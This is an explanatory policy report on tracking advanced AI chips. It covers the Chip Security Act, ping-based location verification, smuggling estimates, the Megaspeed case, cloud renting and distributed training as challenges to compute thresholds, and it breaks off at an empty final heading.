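# Criticisms and limits of tracking advanced AI chips

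## What chip tracking is and what it assumes

Chip tracking means recording who holds each advanced AI chip and checking where the chip is, from the factory to the data center. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Analysts usually compare the capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies, whereas anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them.

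Chip tracking has two kinds of supporters. US legislators want to catch diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that export rules forbid. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Researchers who favor an international limit on AI development want to use tracking more broadly, to find undeclared computing clusters in any country.

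### One chip, from factory to scrap

Most schemes center on a chip registry, a record of each chip's identity, owner and location, which holders update when they sell, move or scrap the chip. If Nvidia designs a chip and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes it, the entry is created at the factory with a model name, a serial number and the first owner. Every later check would miss a chip that left the factory without an entry. Recent chips also each carry a unique secret cryptographic key for signing messages, and the registry would hold the matching public key.

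The chip then goes to a server maker, which typically mounts eight of them in one machine. The registry records the change of holder and ties the chip's number to the server's. From then on, people buy, ship and count servers rather than individual chips, so the paperwork can still look correct after someone removes a chip and takes it elsewhere.

Custody tracking follows a chip through each holder to its final user. When a reseller buys a server containing the chip, the registry entry needs the date of sale, the buyer, the destination, any export license and the end user the buyer names. Servers can change hands several times without leaving their boxes, and the registry depends on each holder to report the next one.

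When a chip reaches the data center, the operator adds the address and installation date to its record. The chip's owner, operator and user may by now be three different parties, because many data centers rent out their chips over a network. A tenant who uses a chip remotely never appears in the chain of physical holders. Once the chip is installed, powered and connected, location verification can begin. This term covers any method of checking that a chip is at the location listed in its record.

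Years later, the operator resells the chip, returns it for repair or scraps it. A resale starts the chain again with the new owner. The registry needs proof that a scrapped chip was destroyed, because chips recorded as scrapped are the only ones nobody will look for later.

The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on the subject, would build only part of this. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsors it. Under the text in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the Commerce Department could keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user, and could demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chip. The record would cover only chips that go abroad, and it is optional, since the text says the Secretary of Commerce "may" keep it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman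 (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, considers this a mistake, partly because a later treaty could draw on such a record.

### Timing a reply

A registry holds what people have reported. Checking those reports requires visiting the chip or getting a signal from it. Phones and laptops can determine their location by satellite, but AI chips need ping-based location verification, which uses signal delay, according to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* (GeoComply sells location verification).

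A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals cover about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, and the trip goes both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. Suppose a chip is recorded as being in Singapore, and a server there gets the signed reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

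If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen. The chip may still be elsewhere, because a busy network, slow software or an indirect cable route can also delay the reply, and an operator can add delay on purpose. Nobody can make the reply arrive sooner than physics allows, so a quick reply can rule out Shenzhen, but the method gives a maximum distance, not an exact position.

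The fiber figure slightly understates how far away a chip could be. Radio signals travel at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which is 300 km per millisecond. If an opponent is willing to build a special radio link, the safe limit for a 10-millisecond reply is therefore 1,500 km. This doesn't change the conclusion in the Singapore case, but it could for a chip near a border.

With several servers in different cities, the verifier gets several circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, which ordinary network delays easily exceed. The method can distinguish countries that are far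 enough apart, but often not two data centers in one city, and it doesn't show who is using the chip.

The location check depends on the chip signing its answer with a secret key. A machine in Singapore can't fool the check by forwarding the question to a chip in Shenzhen, because waiting for the chip's answer adds a delay. But someone who copied the key out of the chip could answer from Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, concedes in *The Chip Security Act* that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they are cheap and still deter smuggling, especially at large data centers, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is good if each chip has to be cracked separately, but much weaker if a single software flaw works on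 all of them.

Nvidia already runs such a system, Fleet Intelligence, which estimates location from server data and signal delay (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). On November 30, 2026, the company said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as part of a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and no total for its chips in use, so the share covered cannot be calculated.

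### Two aims, two scopes

Enforcing export controls and finding undeclared clusters require different records. An export officer is concerned with chips that reach a forbidden place or user, and so not with a chip in Texas. Someone enforcing a worldwide limit on AI training would care about a cluster in Texas as much as one in Shanghai.

The Chip Security Act serves the export aim. In Huizenga's June 2026 text it applies to data-center AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, and it expressly leaves out chips in the United States. There is no minimum number, so a single exported chip counts. Nor does the bill insist on pings. Commerce could accept any of four kinds of mechanism:

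- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a US company, or another that Commerce trusts, that all its chips are accounted for and under its control through repair and disposal;
- ping-based location verification;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

Commerce could also vary the requirement by region and by company. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents this choice as a strength, since audits suit data centers that pings can't reach because operators keep them off the internet for security. But a chip can be covered by the bill without anyone having measured where it is. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors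 make some of their visits at short notice.

The bill would create a way to notice a diverted chip, but not to stop it from working. It gives Commerce no mandate for a kill switch, for geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area) or for location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to prevent large training runs that inspectors do not know about. To do this, it would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, wherever it is, including in the countries that signed. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, so the rule would cover university laboratories and small companies as well as giant data centers.

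Partial detection can also be more useful for export controls than for a treaty. Catching half of all smuggled chips makes smuggling slower and more expensive, and each seized shipment is a gain. But a treaty that finds half of the secret clusters may achieve very little if the remaining clusters are enough for the project it was meant to prevent.

### The bill's progress

Huizenga, Foster and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on May 15, 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The text from Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act* (2025), was short and strict, giving Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on the chips themselves. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft filed with the House Rules Committee in July, would have added the measure to that year's defense bill. It already listed audits and certifications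 as alternatives to location pings.

On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text, which it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page. The rewrite gave industry and Commerce more time. According to Rehman's comparison, it extended the deadline for the basic requirement from 180 days to one year, and the deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms from one year to two. Commerce would then have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, so they could come as late as four years after the law. The new version only permits Commerce to require them, whereas the 2025 version obliged it to.

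The June 2026 amendment, which Huizenga offered to the House defense bill, is softer still. The committee text called for mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment ties them to the recommendations of a Commerce report due 210 days after enactment. The final rule "may include", but no longer has to include, a duty to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces export controls, when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip. Commerce could also waive the whole section if foreign chips outside the rules were putting American ones at an undue disadvantage.

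The defense bill matters because Congress passes one every year, and measures that would stall on their own can become law as part of it. In July 2026, the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills were set to join the Senate's version (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The chair of the Senate Banking Committee did not signal his support for the chip measures until December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg, wrote on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three bills and that the package could appear within days. As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act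 was close to passage but not yet law. If it passes this month with the one-year deadline intact, the basic requirement may not bind anyone until December 2027.

### Four premises

The case for tracking rests on four premises, and critics attack them one by one:

1. The record covers nearly all the chips that matter.
2. The record is true, both about where each chip is and about who uses it.
3. Dangerous AI work needs more chips than anyone can keep off the record.
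4. The costs are acceptable.

Any tracking scheme may miss chips that were already sold and in use when it began, as well as chips that are smuggled later. Even when a chip is recorded, its entry may name a shell company as the owner, or the entry may be accurate while a banned customer rents the chip from abroad.

A treaty depends on the premise about dangerous work, but export enforcement doesn't, because the law forbids diverting a chip whatever it is later used for. For a treaty, the number of chips that dangerous work needs determines how complete and accurate the record must be. Let U be the largest number of chips that one actor could gather outside the record, counting chips with false entries, and let N be the number that a dangerous project needs. Tracking can reliably expose the project only while U is smaller than N. Better registries reduce U, but they can't prevent N from falling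 when something lets developers do the same work with less computing.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated only $12 million in government spending over 2026–2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten more employees at BIS. Exporters of these chips already need a license, so the budget office did not treat new license conditions, including the security mechanisms, as a cost imposed on business. The figure excludes what chipmakers and their customers would pay, as well as the effects of any new security holes and of any customers switching to another country's chips.

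## Chips and users that the record misses

Companies sold millions of AI chips before anyone had to register them, so any register would start out missing many of them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 through 2025. Few of these chips report their location to anyone; Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000.

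According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a firmware update (new low-level software for the chip) would be enough to add location checks to some chips already in use. But the owner has to install it, and someone holding a smuggled chip has a strong reason not to. Even with the update, a chip without a secret signing key couldn't give a trustworthy reply. An update also can't add features that need new circuits, such as a tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

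The Chip Security Act would not cover many of the chips already installed, because the committee text that Rehman quotes applies only to exports and transfers. A chip already in a Malaysian data center seems to fall outside the Act while it stays with its owner, but it would be covered if it were later sold.

### How growth changes the gap

Because sales are growing so fast, old chips soon become a small part of the total. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that this continues, that owners register every new chip, and that they retire no old ones. (The calculation is the author's own, not Epoch AI's.) If sales have grown at this rate for long enough, the total ever sold grows at the same rate, and the unregistered share after n years is

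unregistered share = 1 ÷ 2.5ⁿ.

The share falls to 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a faster growth rate for total capacity, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the share would fall to 30%, 9% and 3%.

The absolute amount of unregistered computing stays the same, however. If registration had begun at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents would still be outside the register three years later. These chips would eventually be retired, since Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at 3 to 6 years, but more efficient algorithms could make the surviving ones more useful in the meantime. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, each year of delay in starting registration multiplies the unregistered stock by 2.5.

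As a register of chips grows, the same error rate leaves more chips unaccounted for. If 1% of chips have wrong or missing entries, that amounts to 100,000 chips in a register of 10 million and 250,000 in a register of 25 million. An official could truthfully report 99% accuracy in both cases, even though the number of chips that someone might gather outside the record had more than doubled. For a treaty, the number of unaccounted-for chips is the figure to compare with the number a dangerous project needs.

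### Smuggled chips

Smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited by Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar median estimate of 466,000, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. In computing power, its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents. That was about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's, and about as much as the AI developer xAI had at the time.

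Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it collected cases from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 157,000 chips. It reduced that total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips (38 to 150 in 2024) by each vendor's yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips). It then ran simulations with random values for each uncertain number, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents for the export side and 700,000 for the Chinese side.

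The two results overlap, which supports the estimate, but the evidence for them is thin. Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the computing power on the export side, and both were still allegations when Epoch AI counted them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China.

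The share of smuggling that investigators detect is even less certain. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 80%. If investigators found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1 million at 10%.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the 2024 figure at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI took its vendor model for that year largely from CNAS, and Aqib Zakaria's estimate for 2025 also started from the CNAS figure.

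Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might ordinary disagreements between customs offices, such as classifying the same goods differently. The figures therefore support the estimate without proving it.

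C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (Kondi, 2026). Its report, *Covert Compute*, also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The report describes a third route, in which companies whose real owners are hard to identify buy chips, and uses Megaspeed as the example.

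The university purchases were easy to overlook. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products handled many of the deals, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). In one contract, a state research institute ordered four A100s, which the United States has restricted since 2022.

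Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary servers. Kondi counted only chips that public documents mention by name, and considers the totals almost certainly too low. The documents are much better evidence of the routes chips take than of the number of chips moved. A register would help with some of these routes more than others. If a server disappears from a registered site in Malaysia, the register no longer matches the site, but an A100 may have changed hands several times before any register existed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) notes that timing checks don't help much either while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

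### Chips made in China

A Chinese company needs no American license to design, make and sell a chip in China, so the Chip Security Act cannot apply to that chip. According to Epoch AI, China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from legal imports and domestic production combined. A new US register would record few of them.

Chinese chips reduce what export enforcement achieves, though their use is not a failure of that enforcement. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, controls on chipmaking equipment make these chips more expensive to mass-produce, and their software is buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but to train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

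The problem is more serious for a treaty, which would need China to register its own production and let others check the count. American records can't substitute for that. Even within the Western supply chain, a record kept by Nvidia is incomplete. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

### A true address with a false owner

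A register can list the correct address for every chip and still be wrong about who controls the chips. Critics now cite the Megaspeed case, much of which remains unproven.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts Megaspeed's history, drawing on the *New York Times*. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore company, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers needed no license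 because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Kondi adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

None of this proves that Megaspeed was a Chinese front or that it diverted any chips. The Department of Justice (2026) has confirmed a criminal investigation. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List, so its suppliers need a license they will probably not get (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that diversion had happened. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no reports of criminal charges. BIS listed six other companies at the same time, reportedly including an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips.

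Megaspeed also denies the allegations. Nvidia's defense of Megaspeed has become less definite, according to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive told the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In his Senate statement two days later, he wrote only that he had not believed it was doing so.

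Location checks can help find missing chips, but they can't show whether the company holding them is a front for someone else. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for anything from none to all of the other 50,000 having gone to China, and working location checks could narrow that range a great deal. But if Megaspeed was a front, the 86,000 chips at their proper addresses were also a problem, and location checks would have missed it because a register entry naming Megaspeed and a data center in Malaysia would have passed every test.

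Finding the real owner takes corporate records. Avellar recommends that exporters use specialized software to search company filings for hidden links to banned firms. This can work before a sale, but Avellar notes that it can't serve as ongoing monitoring. Ownership can also change, as Megaspeed's did just before its large purchases. Nvidia now plans to send inspectors to foreign data centers, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Inspectors can count servers, but that won't show who really owns the company.

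### Rented chips

Remote access is a harder problem because it requires no smuggling or false names. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them from a data center in Malaysia, train a model on them, and take the finished files home. The register stays correct because the chips' location and owner don't change. Some Chinese firms carried their data abroad on hard drives to do this, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a summary of 2025 news reports. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made the same objection to the first version of the bill. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases.

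Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access the "path of least resistance" around controls on physical chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 are available to rent. This is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could use, not an estimate of their actual use. It is nearly 14 times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, which excludes rented chips.

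Until recently most such renting was legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts it when the amounts are large. To enforce the restriction, officials need to know who is renting the chips, but a register of possession lists only who holds them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore argues for "know your customer" rules, which make cloud companies identify their clients as banks do. Much of the data already exists. Ansari notes that providers record which chips a customer uses, and for how long, so they can bill for them, but each provider has records only for its own customers.

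Rented chips are easier for regulators to control than smuggled ones in one respect. A provider can cut off a tenant, but nobody has a comparable way to recover a chip that has reached Shenzhen.

### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, made the most direct comparison of ways to check a chip's location. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise sets out the results. They considered five categories:

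- physical inspections;
- inspections by mail;
- inspections by video;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based location verification.

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The rest were not secure enough, and some also did poorly on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar likewise considers video tours easier to manipulate than in-person visits. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria. That standard is stricter than the Chip Security Act, under which Commerce could accept a trusted company's periodic statement that its chips are accounted for.

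The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, so the preference for pings doesn't depend on one favorable set of assumptions. But this result only ranks the two methods, and pings could come first in every scenario while still missing most diverted chips.

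Feldgoise says ping-based verification has serious limitations and wants physical inspections to supplement it, especially to follow up on suspicious cases. He thinks enforcement cannot prevent smuggling completely, and he says the amount of smuggling that tracking would deter is unknowable.

### Leads and higher costs

Supporters reply that tracking doesn't need to be complete. Feldgoise expects it would give BIS leads when a chip turned up outside its intended location and force smugglers to spend more. Avellar similarly argues that a check someone can evade is still worthwhile if evasion is expensive. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS currently has no reliable way to know where chips end up after their first export.

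But a lead is only useful if someone acts on it, and the government acted slowly in the Megaspeed case. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police in June, the same month that Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia said it never received a formal warning, and McGuire writes that other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed after the block. It isn't clear that another lead would have made the government act faster.

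A register with working location checks could at least have shown how many chips were missing and from which sites. McGuire considers the number of chips diverted the most important unanswered question, and Nvidia's chief executive either could not or would not answer it.

Staffing is a further constraint. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and Avellar writes that even the $450 million requested for the agency for 2027 would not make up the shortfall. The Chip Security Act would add the equivalent of about ten employees, while a register of 10 million chips with a 1% error rate would produce 100,000 discrepancies. These would be easier to manage if honest mistakes were scattered over thousands of sites, because 50,000 chips missing from one customer would stand out, although four A100s in a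 university's order would not. Tracking is therefore likely to produce much better leads on large smuggling operations, which Feldgoise says enforcement should target, than on small ones.

Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a $250,000 server might fetch $375,000 to $500,000. Tracking would deter profit-seeking smugglers if the expense and risk it added exceeded that markup, but state-backed buyers might simply pay more. According to the Justice Department, prosecutors have charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the current administration, over chips worth billions of dollars, which suggests that the risk of prosecution is real but modest.

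Under a treaty meant to prevent a particular training run, authorities would also have to act on leads much sooner. Large runs take months, but about two years passed between Commerce's first suspicions of Megaspeed and the blacklisting.

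## Whether dangerous training needs a detectable number of chips

Registers count chips, but laws measure a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also ban further training of an existing model, called fine-tuning, above 10²³ FLOP.

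To compare these compute thresholds with a register, convert them into chips:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training).

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at a precision common in training. If a developer achieves 40% of that rate for 100 days, each chip performs about 3.5×10²¹ FLOP. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need about 29,000 H100s, one of 10²⁵ about 2,900, and one of 10²⁴ about 290. If the run lasted 200 days, the developer would need half as many.

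Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China. That is more than 20 times the largest of these numbers, though nobody knows how many of those chips a single buyer could gather. The treaty's limit is much harder to police than California's because 290 chips fill only about 36 ordinary servers.

### How separate sites train one model

The largest data centers use too much power and land to hide, but advances in distributed training have made large-scale training on scattered hardware more feasible. In ordinary training, the chips work through a batch of data, combine their changes to the model and start on the next batch. They do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, so developers have kept them in one building with very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized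 training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method from 2023, gets around this by making the exchanges rare:

1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H.
3. It works out how far its copy has moved from the shared version and sends that difference.
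4. A coordinator averages the differences, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

If θ is the shared model and θₘ is the copy at site m after H steps, the update is

new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θₘ) over all sites,

where α sets the size of the step. In the simplest case α is 1, and the new model is just the average of the copies. Because one exchange replaces H of them, total traffic falls by a factor of H. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Developers can also shrink each message by sending only the largest changes and rounding them off.

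*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published training run over ordinary internet connections. The sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which together cut traffic by a factor of about 4,400. In each round they trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds communicating, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. At most 20 participants contributed to any one update, although at least 70 took part over the whole run.

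The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 4.8×10²³ FLOP here. That is about half the treaty's limit, a twentieth of the EU threshold and 1/210 of California's. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in the conventional way in 2023, on nearly twice as much text. The newer model did worse than Llama on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect.

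No larger run of this kind seems to have been completed since. In July 2026, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues reported in *Agora* that they had trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. By the same formula, it took about 2.6×10²² FLOP, far less than Covenant-72B. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a much bigger model on Covenant's network, but a plan is only weak evidence that such a run can be done.

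Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in runs of this type has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, these runs would catch up around mid-2031. They would pass a fixed threshold much sooner. Growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the end of 2027.

Epoch AI doubts that volunteer projects can collect enough chips to reach the frontier this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, the largest such project so far, which simulates proteins. At its peak, Folding@home had enough computing power for a run of about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which would exceed the EU threshold but not California's. Volunteer projects also recruit in public, and Covenant coordinated its run on a public blockchain, so they show that the method works but not that anyone could assemble as many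 chips in secret.

### What scattering costs

The 94.5% figure accounts only for the time chips sit idle. Training at separate sites also wastes some of the work, because the copies of the model drift in different directions and then have to be averaged. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much to get the same result. By a naive extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much as one site. That is consistent with every eightfold increase in sites multiplying the computing needed by 1.5, but nobody has tested this rule at anything like that scale.

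Large companies have their own reasons to improve distributed training. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5, and Google Gemini 1.5, across several data centers. The main constraint is electricity, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites.

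Breakdowns are another reason, because in ordinary training a single failed chip can stall all the others. In Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips train independently, and a coordinator combines whatever updates arrive without waiting for slower groups. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40% with one group to 86% with 16. Google tested the method on only thousands of real chips, but the resulting models scored about as well on the usual benchmarks as models trained the standard way.

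Regulators could easily find a company's gigawatt sites. But if the law measured each site separately, they could still undercount the compute used in a training run split across several sites, so a compute threshold has to apply to the model rather than to each site.

### Splitting work to stay below a limit

Kryś and colleagues use the term compute structuring for splitting a training run into smaller jobs so that none of them triggers oversight. The name recalls bank customers who make many small deposits to avoid a reporting rule. Structuring is more practical when the jobs communicate only rarely, because they no longer need to share a building or a cloud provider. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

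Cloud providers can often recognize AI training from its pattern of power and network use. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but the accuracy falls when a customer spreads the training over several providers. A proposal in Ansari's survey would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. This works across providers only if they share their totals. Ansari writes that the EU, the United States and Britain have so far all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical check.

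Defenders of tracking can cite Kryś and colleagues, who argue that scattering chips across sites doesn't reduce the number a project needs. The losses from averaging increase that number. Using eight sites would raise the 29,000 H100s needed for a 10²⁶ run to about 43,000, and the sixfold penalty would raise them to about 174,000. A register of individual chips would include them all, but a rule that registers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would omit smaller groups.

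This is a good argument for counting chips instead of clusters, but it helps only against a project that uses unregistered chips. Such a project would have to gather more of them, and each extra purchase would give someone another chance to notice. If it rented registered chips instead, the register would not show which ones were working together. Even 174,000 H100s are less than 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, so the extra demand wouldn't stand out in the total. The penalty is also small for a project with only a few sites.

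Fine-tuning weakens the argument further. A developer who starts from a model someone else has released skips most of the computing, and Kryś and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially well suited to scattered chips. Much of it consists of having the model attempt problems and scoring its answers, which many machines can do separately. Epoch AI's largest example, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines this way. That may be why the proposed treaty's limit for fine-tuning is ten times lower than its limit for training.

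### When the same work takes less computing

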